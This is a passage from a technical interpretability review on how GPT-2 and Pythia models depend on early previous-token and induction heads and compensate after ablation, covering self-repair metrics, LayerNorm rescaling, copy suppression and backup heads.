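|---|---|---|---|
| L4H11 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads that aren't induction heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| L4H11 and those 24 heads | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| All 30 heads | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Removing L4H11 alone hardly affects copying, and removing the 24 other heads does only moderate damage, less than one of the five random sets of 24, which destroyed 36.1% of the gain. But removing L4H11 and the 24 together destroys 72.9% of the gain, nearly five times the sum of the separate effects, even though the five strongest induction heads remain.

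The most likely explanation is that some of the 24 heads provide the same information as L4H11. L2H2 and L3H3 are natural candidates because both attend strongly to the previous token, but the experiment doesn't show which heads do this. The 24 also include later heads, such as two name movers, so some of the damage may come from losing other ways to copy.

L4H11 seems to matter far more in the name task than on repeated blocks of tokens. Removing it from the isolated name-task circuit reduces the logit difference by at least a third. That circuit lacks most of the heads that can substitute for L4H11, which could explain much of the contrast. The texts also differ. Only "John" repeats in the name task, but in a repeated block of 128 tokens, the tokens two and three places back also match, so heads that record those tokens can help find the right place.

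Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found a similar pattern in a separately trained model with GPT-2 small's design. On sequences with a single repeated token, the intact model gave the right continuation 16.1% of the time. Zero-ablating any one of three induction heads lowered this by 5 to 10 percentage points, while doing the same to any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point. The previous-token heads tested did not include L6H9, the model's strongest, so the result doesn't show that every previous-token head is dispensable.

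A smaller GPT-2-style model, with eight layers and 51 million parameters, provides a clearer example of overlapping heads. Xu trained it on children's stories mixed with passages containing a secret code and a later request for it. In one training run, four layer-0 heads retrieved the code.

| Layer-0 heads removed | Correct codes |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| L0H3 | 83.1% |
| L0H6 | 80.7% |
| L0H14 | 77.2% |
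| L0H15 | 59.6% |
| All four | 15.1% |
| Four other layer-0 heads | 84.7% |

The four separate losses add up to 36.6 percentage points, about half of the 69.2 points lost when all four heads are missing. The circuit's location also varied with the random seed. In the other five runs, Xu's method identified heads in layers 5 to 7, though in at least one of those runs the same four layer-0 heads also mattered. A head's number is therefore a poor guide to its role in a retrained GPT-2.

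### How far this holds in other models

Wang repeated the removals in other models. The table also includes a different intervention, which deletes two directions from the residual stream.

| Model | Copying gain destroyed: five induction heads | Whole community | Random set of the same size | Two directions | Rise in natural-text loss from deleting the two directions (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
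| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 101.3% | 63.5% | – | – |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% | 85.9% | 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | – | – | – | 89.5% | 8.6 |

A figure above 100% means the copy became harder to predict than the first block. GPT-Neo, an EleutherAI model similar in design to GPT-2, isn't good evidence, because removing random heads did nearly as much damage as removing its induction heads or its community. Within the GPT-2 family, the five strongest induction heads are important in the small model but almost dispensable in the medium and large ones.

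To choose the two directions, Wang first found the ten directions that the heads, embeddings and unembedding use most strongly overall. From these, Wang took the two with the most position information relative to token information. For Pythia, which has no position embeddings to compare with, Wang estimated the position information from the residual stream in the middle of the model. If $V$ holds the two directions as columns, the deletion replaces the stream $x$ with

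$$x - VV^\top x$$

at the input of every layer and before the unembedding. In GPT-2 small, this raised the loss on the copied block from 0.25 to 11.89 nats but changed the loss on the first block only from 12.56 to 12.84. Deleting two random directions destroyed just 0.2% of the gain.

This result fits the idea that induction depends on position information that comes partly from early heads. The deletion could have stopped L4H11 from finding the previous token or disrupted the induction heads directly, and the result doesn't show which. The deletion is also much less selective than removing a community. In GPT-2 small, loss on natural text rises by 1.6 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 5. In the Pythia models, the rise is at least 8 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 3,000 or more, so the loss of copying there is part of a general collapse.

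### Which links have researchers tested?

The evidence for some links in these circuits comes from experiments that change an early head's output, while the evidence for others comes only from weights or attention patterns. The evidence for GPT-2 small is below.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| L2H2 and L4H11 to the induction heads' keys, in the name task | Path patching from the early heads, and their removal from the isolated circuit |
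| L4H11 to the keys of all five of Wang's induction heads | Weights |
| L4H11 to the copying of repeated text | Removal from the full model, alone and with other heads |
| L0H1 and L3H0 to the S-inhibition heads' values | Path patching from the early heads, and removal of the duplicate-token class |
| L0H10 to the S-inhibition heads' keys | Path patching from the early head |
| S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries | Path patching, with the change in attention measured |

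Path patching tests a single link more precisely than removal, but it doesn't show how the whole model responds to a missing head. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) intervened on individual signals between heads in the name task and confirmed that they directly change later heads' attention. It also found that processing further downstream sometimes noticeably affected the model's final performance. According to *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), a second method confirmed Wang and colleagues' account of what information moves through the circuit.

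Weights can poorly predict the damage from removing a head. In Wang's map, layer-0 heads mostly write in directions that heads in layers 1 to 7 read less than expected by chance. Yet removing the duplicate-token heads, two of which are in layer 0, does some of the greatest damage to the name circuit. A few strong connections can matter even when most connections between the same layers are weak, and a head's signal can also reach later heads through an MLP.

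The neurons with the strongest links into the induction heads are concentrated in layer 4, where the MLP receives L4H11's output immediately. Wang found that removing the 1,000 most strongly linked neurons reduced the copying gain by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Removing only the top 100 reduced it by less than 1%. Neurons therefore carry part of the information that induction depends on, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from L4H11.

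## Do later layers make up for a missing early head?

Later layers in GPT-2 partly make up for removing many of the late heads, but there is much less evidence that they do this for early heads. Removing an early head sometimes does little harm. This can happen because later layers restore the lost information, because the head's output wasn't needed for that text, or because another head already supplied the same information.

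### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda compare the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the removed head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a late head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Resample ablation usually brings this effect close to zero, a change of about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and later components have made up 60% of the loss.

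Suppose an early head has a direct effect of 0.05, but removing it lowers the logit by 0.6. The result is −0.6 − (−0.05) = −0.55. Later components have lowered the logit by a further 0.55, which is downstream breakage. A negative result indicates breakage only if the head normally raises the correct token's logit directly. If a head's direct effect is −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by 0.2, the result is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, even though later components have offset part of the change.

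Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated heads one at a time in several model families. For GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models, they used a million tokens of the Pile. They averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, because most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens. By this measure, the models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, though the amount varied between heads.

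Repair varied even more between tokens. Two late heads in Pythia-410M, L22H11 and L20H6, seemed to be repaired on average, but results for individual tokens were widely scattered. L20H14 also has a significant direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Repair sometimes exceeded the lost direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda report, only anecdotally, that the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads. They suggest that the model may need these basic operations on every text and so has heads dedicated to them.

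L4H11 has no direct effect on the final word in the name task, so when the formula is applied to the difference between the two names' logits, it counts the whole loss from removing L4H11 as breakage.

### Why a small value is ambiguous for an early head

When a head has almost no direct effect, the second term of the formula is close to zero, and self-repair is simply the change in the logit. A value near zero then shows only that removing the head did little overall harm. At least three explanations fit that result, and further experiments could separate them:

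| Explanation | If the substitute is removed too | If the substitute is held at its intact output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing needed the head's output on this text | There is no substitute | There is no substitute |
| Another head already supplied the same information | Large loss | Almost no loss |
| A later component changed and restored the information | Large loss | Large loss |

Only the last of these explanations is repair. Wang's experiments with L4H11 rule out the first explanation for repeated text, because removing that head did great damage once 24 related heads were also missing. The likeliest substitutes, L2H2 and L3H3, are in earlier layers than L4H11, so their outputs can't change in response to its removal. If the model still works without L4H11 because of these two heads, it already had another source of the information and repaired nothing. This would also fit Rushing and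 Nanda's anecdote about previous-token heads.

Choosing tokens by direct effect makes sense for a head that acts on the output, but it creates another problem for a previous-token head. It selects tokens where the head happens to raise the right logit directly, and an induction head may not depend on the previous-token head's output at those tokens.

Researchers have also used direct effects to find the components that compensate. Ahmad and colleagues point out that this measure becomes less reliable further from the output, and argue that this is why every compensating component found so far is in the late layers. If an MLP in layer 1 restored a signal from L0H1, it might have no noticeable direct effect, and the search would miss it. Ahmad and colleagues instead replace a component's output with its output on a matched prompt that has the opposite answer, and measure how the final answer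 changes. They do this in the intact model and again after altering an earlier component. Comparing the two results shows whether the later component's total contribution has changed.

McGrath and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity in Chinchilla 7B. In their examples, after they ablated one attention layer, a single later attention layer increased its direct effect and the others hardly changed. They note that the later layer may have replaced only the lost contribution to the logits, or may also have restored the missing features for other components to use. Distinguishing these two possibilities would require ablating several layers together.

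### Freezing later components

A more direct test is to stop a later component from responding. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, remove a set of heads $S$ and then repeat the run with a component $u$ frozen at its output from the intact model. The repair due to $u$ is

$$R(u) = m(S \text{ removed}) - m(S \text{ removed},\ u \text{ frozen})$$

where $m$ measures performance, such as the logit of the correct token. A positive value means that the change in $u$ was helping, while a negative value means that it was adding to the damage.

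This is useful in cases like the last version of the earlier toy sum, where MLP B's loss of 1.0 and late head C's gain of 1.0 cancel. Freezing B and C separately gives $R(B) = -1.0$ and $R(C) = 1.0$, showing both the breakage and the repair. Freezing every later component and the final LayerNorm scale together leaves only the change in direct effect, and $R$ equals Rushing and Nanda's self-repair.

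Gong and colleagues first applied the test to late heads. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small lowered the difference between the two names' logits only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing these eight heads at their outputs from the intact model lowered the difference by a further 0.57, so their response was helping to compensate. That drop is about half the 1.11 rise in their direct effect, which suggests that other changes in the model would also partly replace the backups.

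They also removed sets of induction heads and duplicate-token heads, and measured how well the model predicted repeated random tokens. To predict which of the remaining heads would do the repairing, they used how much more damage removing a head does once the first set is missing. The rank correlation between this prediction and $R(u)$ was 0.20 for name movers and 0.19 for induction heads, but only 0.03 for duplicate-token heads.

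The prediction was almost useless for duplicate-token heads, though there may have been little repair to predict. Repeated random tokens may also be a poor test of these heads, since induction heads do most of the copying there. The correlation compares rankings and doesn't show how much repair took place.

### Comparing the residual stream with the intact run

Researchers can also look for recovery inside the model by running the intact and altered versions on the same text and comparing their residual streams after each layer. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a vector into the stream and tracked the cosine similarity between the two streams, the ratio of their lengths, and how much of the injected vector remained. For a removed head, the corresponding vector is $d$, the replacement output minus the normal output. If $x_\ell$ and $x_\ell'$ are the intact and altered streams after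 layer $\ell$, the part of the change that remains is

$$\mathrm{proj}_\ell = \frac{(x_\ell' - x_\ell)\cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

This equals the length of $d$ immediately after the replacement. It falls to zero if later components write the missing vector back.

*Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) uses cosine similarity instead of ordinary distance because the residual stream grows with depth, which can increase the distance between two runs even if the model is suppressing the difference. But growth can also make cosine similarity misleading. For example, if the intact stream is (10, 0) and the altered one is (10, 5), their cosine similarity is 0.89. If later layers add (40, 0) to both, it rises to 0.995, although the second numbers still differ by 5 and the model has recovered nothing. The difference does have less effect on later components, because LayerNorm divides it by a larger scale.

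The projection avoids this mistake but can miss real recovery, because another head may write the same information in a different direction. To check for this, a researcher could remove L4H11 and train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the previous token's identity from the stream. Even a successful probe wouldn't prove recovery, since the information might be in a form that induction heads can't use.

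Restoring intact values one layer at a time shows where the damage still matters. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) scores such restorations by the share of the correct token's logit that they recover. Applied to a removed head, the score is

$$e_\ell = \frac{m_{\text{restored at }\ell} - m_{\text{removed}}}{m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{removed}}}$$

A score of 1 means full recovery, 0 means none, and a negative score means the restored values make things worse. The score is unstable when removing the head did almost no harm, because the denominator is then close to zero. If a researcher restores the whole stream at every position after the removed head, the score is always 1, because everything later is computed from that stream. The test is informative only if it restores only part of the stream, such as one position.

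In the name task, for example, one could remove L4H11 and restore the stream at "went", where the head records "John". The score should be high right after layer 4, before the induction heads read that position, and low after layer 6, when they have already attended to the wrong place. By then the damage would have moved to the second "John", so the low score would not mean that the model had recovered.

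### Do early differences fade?

Some evidence suggests that layers compensate to some extent for missing input. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that a layer's output tends to oppose what the previous layer wrote. When the previous layer's contribution was subtracted from its input, the next layer wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, which is consistent with early repair. This effect was strongest in earlier layers. However, the experiment removed a whole layer's contribution rather than a single head's, and the similarity of two directions doesn't show how much of the missing vector the next layer replaced.

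In *Detecting the Disturbance*, the injected vector also faded. The cosine similarity with the intact run moved back towards 1, which dilution could explain, but the projection onto the injected direction also decayed exponentially, which is better evidence that the model was cancelling the change. However, cancelling an added vector requires no information about the text, while making up for a missing previous-token head would require later layers to identify the previous token again.

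The outcome also depends on the size of the disturbance. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) added random noise to the stream of LLaMA-2-7B. Noise of 1% of the stream's size shrank in relative terms with depth when added at some layers. Noise of 0.01% grew with depth wherever it was added, so a small initial change may not stay small.

Random noise is a poor substitute for a head's output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the residual stream at layer 2 of six models, none of them GPT-2, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect. The models were more sensitive to rotations toward directions that separated meanings, such as male and female subjects, than to rotations toward mixtures of two such directions. The difference was modest. Their fitted curves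 imply that, when a model is equally sensitive to two directions, a rotation toward an even mixture must be only about 5% larger to have the same effect as a rotation toward either one. If a head's output lies along meaningful directions, later layers should suppress the effect of removing it somewhat less than they suppress the effect of noise.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that changes to the stream grew across layers instead of fading. Changes to its direction grew from a distance of 5.0 to 123.8 by the final layer, while changes to its length that started at the same size grew to 38.9. Part of this growth is probably due to the growth of the stream itself, but that can't easily explain why changes in direction ended up more than three times as large as changes in length. Removing an early head generally changes both direction and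 length. LayerNorm removes much of the change in length, but the change in direction can alter where later heads attend.

### Early heads in Pythia

Rivière and Trott (2025) provide a closer comparison in *Start Making Sense(s)*. They studied heads that help Pythia models work out the meaning of ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", for example, these heads attend from "lamb" to "marinated". Rivière and Trott measured how differently a model represented the same word in two sentences, and how well these differences predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

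In Pythia-410M, they ablated six such heads in the first six of the model's 24 layers, then ablated other heads from the same layers for comparison. The six heads affected representations in the first 12 layers more than the comparison heads did, but by the final layers of the fully trained model, the two effects were indistinguishable. Averaged over all layers, ablating the six heads reduced the explained variation in people's ratings by only about 0.1 percentage points more than ablating the comparison heads. The intact model's best layer explained 52% of that variation.

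This fits recovery by later layers, but it also fits overlap between heads, the explanation Rivière and Trott favour. In the much smaller Pythia-14M, which has a sixteenth as many heads, the extra loss was about 3 percentage points out of 15. If several heads in the larger model bring information about "marinated" to "lamb", the final representation can be nearly normal without any later component changing its behaviour.

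Rivière and Trott also zeroed only each head's query and key weights instead of removing the whole head, so it lost its selective attention but could still copy information from the text. They measured the representation of one word rather than the next-token prediction. A missing head could leave that representation almost intact and still harm a later circuit, or change it substantially without harming one.

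### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Models can also recover when part of the input is wrong. Garg and Beck trained a 10-layer attention-only model on number sequences such as "2, 4, 6, 8", then corrupted some of the numbers and asked the model for the next number in the sequence. The model saw no corrupted sequences in training, but still got half the answers right when 40% of the numbers were corrupted.

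To see where recovery happened, Garg and Beck replaced the model's internal values at individual positions with those from the uncorrupted text. At layer 0, replacing the values at a corrupted position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as replacing them at an uncorrupted one. By layers 3 and 4, uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and by the last layers nearly all the effect was at the position of the prediction. They saw the same broad shift in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

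When the number model answered correctly, its cosine similarity with the uncorrupted run at the final position stayed near 0.95 across layers, but when it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the final layer. The model therefore seems to succeed by keeping the final position close to its normal state throughout, rather than by restoring it after it has drifted. Cosine similarity was a less reliable guide in the pretrained models, where correct and failed cases often looked alike.

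Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted input as a separate problem from recovery after an internal ablation. Corrupting a few numbers in the input leaves every head working, and the pattern can still be inferred from the remaining numbers. Removing L4H11 leaves the input intact but eliminates, at every position, one of the heads that process it.

In the number model, they removed four, six or all eight heads from one layer while the input was corrupted. Accuracy stayed close to its usual level on average across the layers tested. That average could hide a large loss at layer 0, where removing all the attention does the most damage in GPT-2.

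## What produces the compensation seen in later layers?

Most of what researchers know about compensation in GPT-2 comes from removing heads in the last few layers, especially the three name movers in layers 9 and 10. After such a removal, LayerNorm amplifies what remains in the residual stream, components that lowered the right token's logit now lower it less, and other heads that promote the same token contribute more. Removing an early head could also cause some of these changes, but they mostly act on the model's prediction and would not restore the information that an early head supplies.

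### Amplification by LayerNorm

LayerNorm can offset part of a loss even if no later head or MLP changes its output. Rushing and Nanda derive the effect for a head in the last layer of a model such as Pythia, where only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding come after it. Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $S$ its LayerNorm scale and $u$ the unembedding vector of the correct token. Ablating the head changes the stream by $\Delta h$ and the scale to $S'$, so the logit goes from $u \cdot r / S$ to $u \cdot (r + \Delta h)/S'$. The difference is

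$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE} = u \cdot \Delta h / S$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the scale stays the same, the logit changes by exactly this amount. If the scale shrinks, the first term raises every positive logit.

The same formula holds for the gap between two tokens' logits. With a scale ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the first term adds 0.2 to a gap of 10 logits. If the head contributed 1 logit to that gap and its replacement contributes nothing, the gap falls by $1.02 - 0.2 = 0.82$ instead of 1.

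The scale usually shrinks because a head's output tends to lengthen the stream. If $h$ is that output and $q$ is the rest of the stream, then

$$\lVert q + h \rVert^2 - \lVert q \rVert^2 = 2\,q \cdot h + \lVert h \rVert^2$$

Zeroing the head therefore shortens the stream unless $h$ points fairly strongly against everything else. Resample ablation replaces $h$ with another vector of similar length, so the stream gets shorter only if $h$ was better aligned with the rest than its replacement is. This is likely on tokens where the head has a large direct effect, since other components are probably promoting the same token. Rushing and Nanda checked this for L11H2 in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale fell on all of them with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation and on 90.66% with resample ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation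 sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct contribution to that logit had been positive.

Estimates of how much LayerNorm contributes differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They sometimes describe this as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. They also capped each token's value between 0 and 100%, because the uncapped ratios were often extreme. An average of 30% could therefore mean that LayerNorm offset the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and none of it on the rest.

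Ahmad and colleagues found that the final LayerNorm accounted for a much smaller share. They studied one MLP neuron in each of their Llama, Gemma and Qwen models as the models judged statements true or false, and altered the activations of earlier neurons that carried the verdict. At most 4.5% of the change in a later neuron's contribution could have come from the final LayerNorm, and at most 0.6% when the altered activations stayed within their natural range. But they replaced each activation with its value for the opposite verdict, or with an exaggerated version of that value, and neither replacement necessarily shortens the residual stream vector. They note that the result doesn't apply to ablations that delete a component's output, so it doesn't contradict the 30% figure.

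The most relevant evidence for GPT-2 small comes from Gong and colleagues, who removed the name mover heads while holding every LayerNorm scale at its value in the intact model. The backup heads still showed about 80% of their usual growth in importance, so LayerNorm rescaling seems to explain some of the compensation in GPT-2 small, but not most of it.

LayerNorm can also contribute to compensation after an early ablation, since it rescales the residual stream before every later component. In the name task, removing L4H11 would probably reduce the norm of the stream at "went". LayerNorm would then amplify the information about "John" that L2H2 has already written there, which would strengthen the induction heads' keys. It would also amplify everything else at that position, and this mechanism only helps if another head has written information about the previous token. At the final "to",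 removing L4H11 can change the scale only through its effects on later heads.

### When later components stop opposing a prediction

McGrath and colleagues found that later MLPs in Chinchilla 7B partly cancel what earlier components write, an effect they call erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. By the usual formula, the other 0.7 of the head's contribution counts as self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Anti-erasure requires the MLP's response to depend on the head. If both responded to the same earlier component instead, the MLP would still subtract 0.7 after the ablation and the logit would fall by the full 1.0.

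Rushing and Nanda traced anti-erasure to individual neurons in the last MLP. They ablated one late head in each of four models, including L9H11 in GPT-2 small, on tokens where the head's direct effect was large. A few neurons offset a substantial part of the loss. These neurons usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model, which moved towards zero after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron on a given token offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

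The neurons that compensate most vary from token to token. When Rushing and Nanda ablated L10H11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. About 40% of the neurons in the last layer also changed slightly, with many of the changes cancelling out, so anti-erasure by a few neurons is only part of what the MLP does after an ablation.

Attention heads can oppose predictions too. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7 in GPT-2 small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components partly predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head's weights fit this account. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the residual stream most strongly predicts a token, L10H7's weights best match that same token in the context. In 84.7% of cases,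 the token it attends to is among the ten whose logits fall most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions on web text remained.

In the name task, L10H7 and L11H10 lower the logit of "Mary" because the name movers are promoting it. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so both heads attend to it less and lower its logit less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference rose after the ablation, and found that these two heads supplied 39% of the net rise. The two can also compensate for each other. If L10H7 is missing, the model still strongly predicts the copied token when L11H10 reads the residual stream, so L11H10 suppresses it more.

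Copy suppression could respond to an early ablation because it depends on the prediction in the residual stream, whichever components produced it. L10H7 also lowers the logit of the correct next token in repeated random text, more than any other head in GPT-2 small. If removing L4H11 and its substitutes weakened the prediction of that token, L10H7 should suppress it less, which would offset part of the loss. But this would happen in layer 10, after the induction heads had failed to attend to the right token, so it would make the drop in the logit smaller without restoring the missing information about the previous token.

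### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues first identified the eight backup heads in the name task and called them backup name movers. Gong and colleagues show that removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone, which indicates how much the model depends on the backups once the name movers are gone.

Backup heads and copy-suppression heads both raise the right name's relative logit after the ablation, but McDougall and colleagues found that their attention changes in opposite directions:

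| Heads | While the name movers promote "Mary" | After the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression (L10H7, L11H10) | Attend more to "Mary" and lower its logit | Attend less to "Mary" and lower its logit less |
| Backup name movers | Attend less to "Mary" | Attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit more |

It is less clear what the backups respond to, but most seem to use some part of the name movers' output other than the part that directly promotes "Mary". McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backups detect that the stream already predicts "Mary" by deleting this part from the name movers' outputs and feeding the result into later heads' queries. Most backups behaved much as before.

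In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models by removing the output of heads like the name movers from the input to selected backup heads only. The backups didn't compensate, though they did when the output was removed for the whole model. Copy-suppression heads did respond to the narrower removal. The Pythia backups therefore seem to depend on changes in other components rather than directly on the missing heads. McDougall and colleagues' analysis of the weights suggests a more direct link in GPT-2 small, so the two model families may differ.

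Gong and colleagues looked for backups without knowing in advance which heads they were. Their method, conditional co-ablation, compares how much it matters to remove a head $u$ from the intact model and from a model that is already missing a set of heads $S$. If $z_M$ is the vector of logits with the set $M$ removed, the score is

$$G(u) = \mathcal{E}\left(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\right)$$

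Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across tokens, weighted by their probabilities in the intact model and averaged over predictions. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%. Removing a head from the intact model lowers one of their logits by 0.1, which gives $\mathcal{E} = 0.0025$. Removing the head when the name movers are already missing lowers the same logit by 1.0, which gives $\mathcal{E} = 0.25$. The head's score is the difference, 0.2475. A head whose removal has an equally large effect in both cases scores zero, even if that effect is large.

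Gong and colleagues took the name movers as $S$ and ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model and 75.8% for measuring importance only after the removal. When $S$ was instead a set of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was 40%, slightly worse than chance, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not simply on how badly the model is damaged.

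The eight top-ranked heads compensated more than the eight documented backups. Freezing the top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random sets of heads, although results for the random sets varied a lot. Some heads outside the documented list therefore seem to compensate as well.

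A high score would be harder to interpret for early heads. In the earlier example with two previous-token heads, removing either head raises the other's importance from 0.018 to 0.675 nats without changing its output. Only the freezing test would show whether a high-scoring head had compensated.

The backup name movers probably help little after an early ablation. Wang and colleagues' isolated circuit includes them but still lost at least half of its preference for the right name without L2H2 and L4H11. Like the name movers, the backups presumably need the position signal from earlier heads to choose between the names.

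### How the compensation divides in GPT-2 XL

Gupta and colleagues measured the contributions of several mechanisms in a single experiment. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 prompts from the name task and zeroed the ten heads that retrieved the right name and had the largest direct effects on the logit difference. They then compared the fall in the logit difference, $H$, with the direct contribution that these heads had made, $D$:

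$$D - H = R + B + N$$

$R$ is the change in the direct contributions of copy-suppression heads, $B$ is the change in those of all other remaining heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final LayerNorm. Together they offset 0.97 logits of the loss:

| Source | Logits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other heads and MLPs ($B$) | 0.51 | 53% |
| Reduced copy suppression ($R$) | 0.32 | 33% |
| Final LayerNorm ($N$) | 0.14 | 14% |

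Copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by 0.41, or about 9%, in the intact model, so this source of compensation was already mostly used up. That may be why other components dominated when 20 or more heads were removed, with $B$ at least twice as large as $R$. LayerNorm never contributed more than 0.21 logits, and it made the loss slightly worse beyond about 140 removed heads.

The 0.51 is a net figure. It includes retrieval heads that Gupta and colleagues had not removed, and any components that made things worse reduce it. A larger response can therefore produce a small net figure. After they removed about 0.85 logits of direct contribution from Pythia-12B, the other heads made up only 0.07 in total. But when Gupta and colleagues held the heads that had helped most at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by a further 0.30.

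Compensation also varied with model size. After a loss of 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M recovered slightly more than all of it, while Pythia-12B recovered only about 0.12. Before the ablation, copy suppression was removing 1.1 logits in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one, so the smaller model could recover more when suppression weakened. Results from GPT-2 small may therefore overstate how well larger models compensate, although Gupta and colleagues didn't compare sizes within the GPT-2 family.

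Ranking heads by direct effect favours late heads. Removing an early head with no direct effect would add nothing to $D$, and any disruption this caused in later layers would lower $B$, which could hide compensation by other components.

### Do later components switch on, or respond in proportion?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later component was already responding to the earlier one, and that an ablation only changes the strength of the signal it receives. The word "backup" suggests a different account, in which a head does nothing until another one fails. A single ablation can't distinguish the two because it tests only one signal strength, so the researchers varied the strength.

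They used pairs of matched prompts with opposite answers and defined a dose $\lambda$. At a dose of 1, an earlier component has its normal output. At −1, it has its output from the other prompt, and at 0 it has the midpoint of the two. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose that the contribution of a later unit $r$ to the right answer is

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes at the midpoint, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it depends on the earlier signal. They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight, because it contributes more as the signal weakens. Three invented units show what different accounts predict:

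| Dose | Opponent: $-0.1 - 0.2\lambda$ | Weak helper: $0.3 - 0.2\lambda$ | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The component that opposes the signal and the one that weakly supports it both follow the same relationship with equal slopes. The third component stays constant until the signal is gone, then changes.

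In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues varied the outputs of two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, on 300 pairs of prompts. Ten heads in the name circuit are in later layers and could respond:

| Head | Role | Slope $\gamma$ | Follows the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Copy suppression | −0.886 | Yes |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| L10H2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| L11H6 | Backup | −0.058 | Yes |
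| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| L11H10 | Copy suppression | −0.035 | No, curved |
| L11H9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H6 | Backup | −0.012 | No clear response |
| L10H1 | Backup | −0.004 | No clear response |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. L10H7's slope is more than twice the other nine heads' slopes combined, which supports the view that copy suppression is a major source of compensation. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. Only two of the 40 new averages were more than two standard errors from the prediction, both for L10H7.

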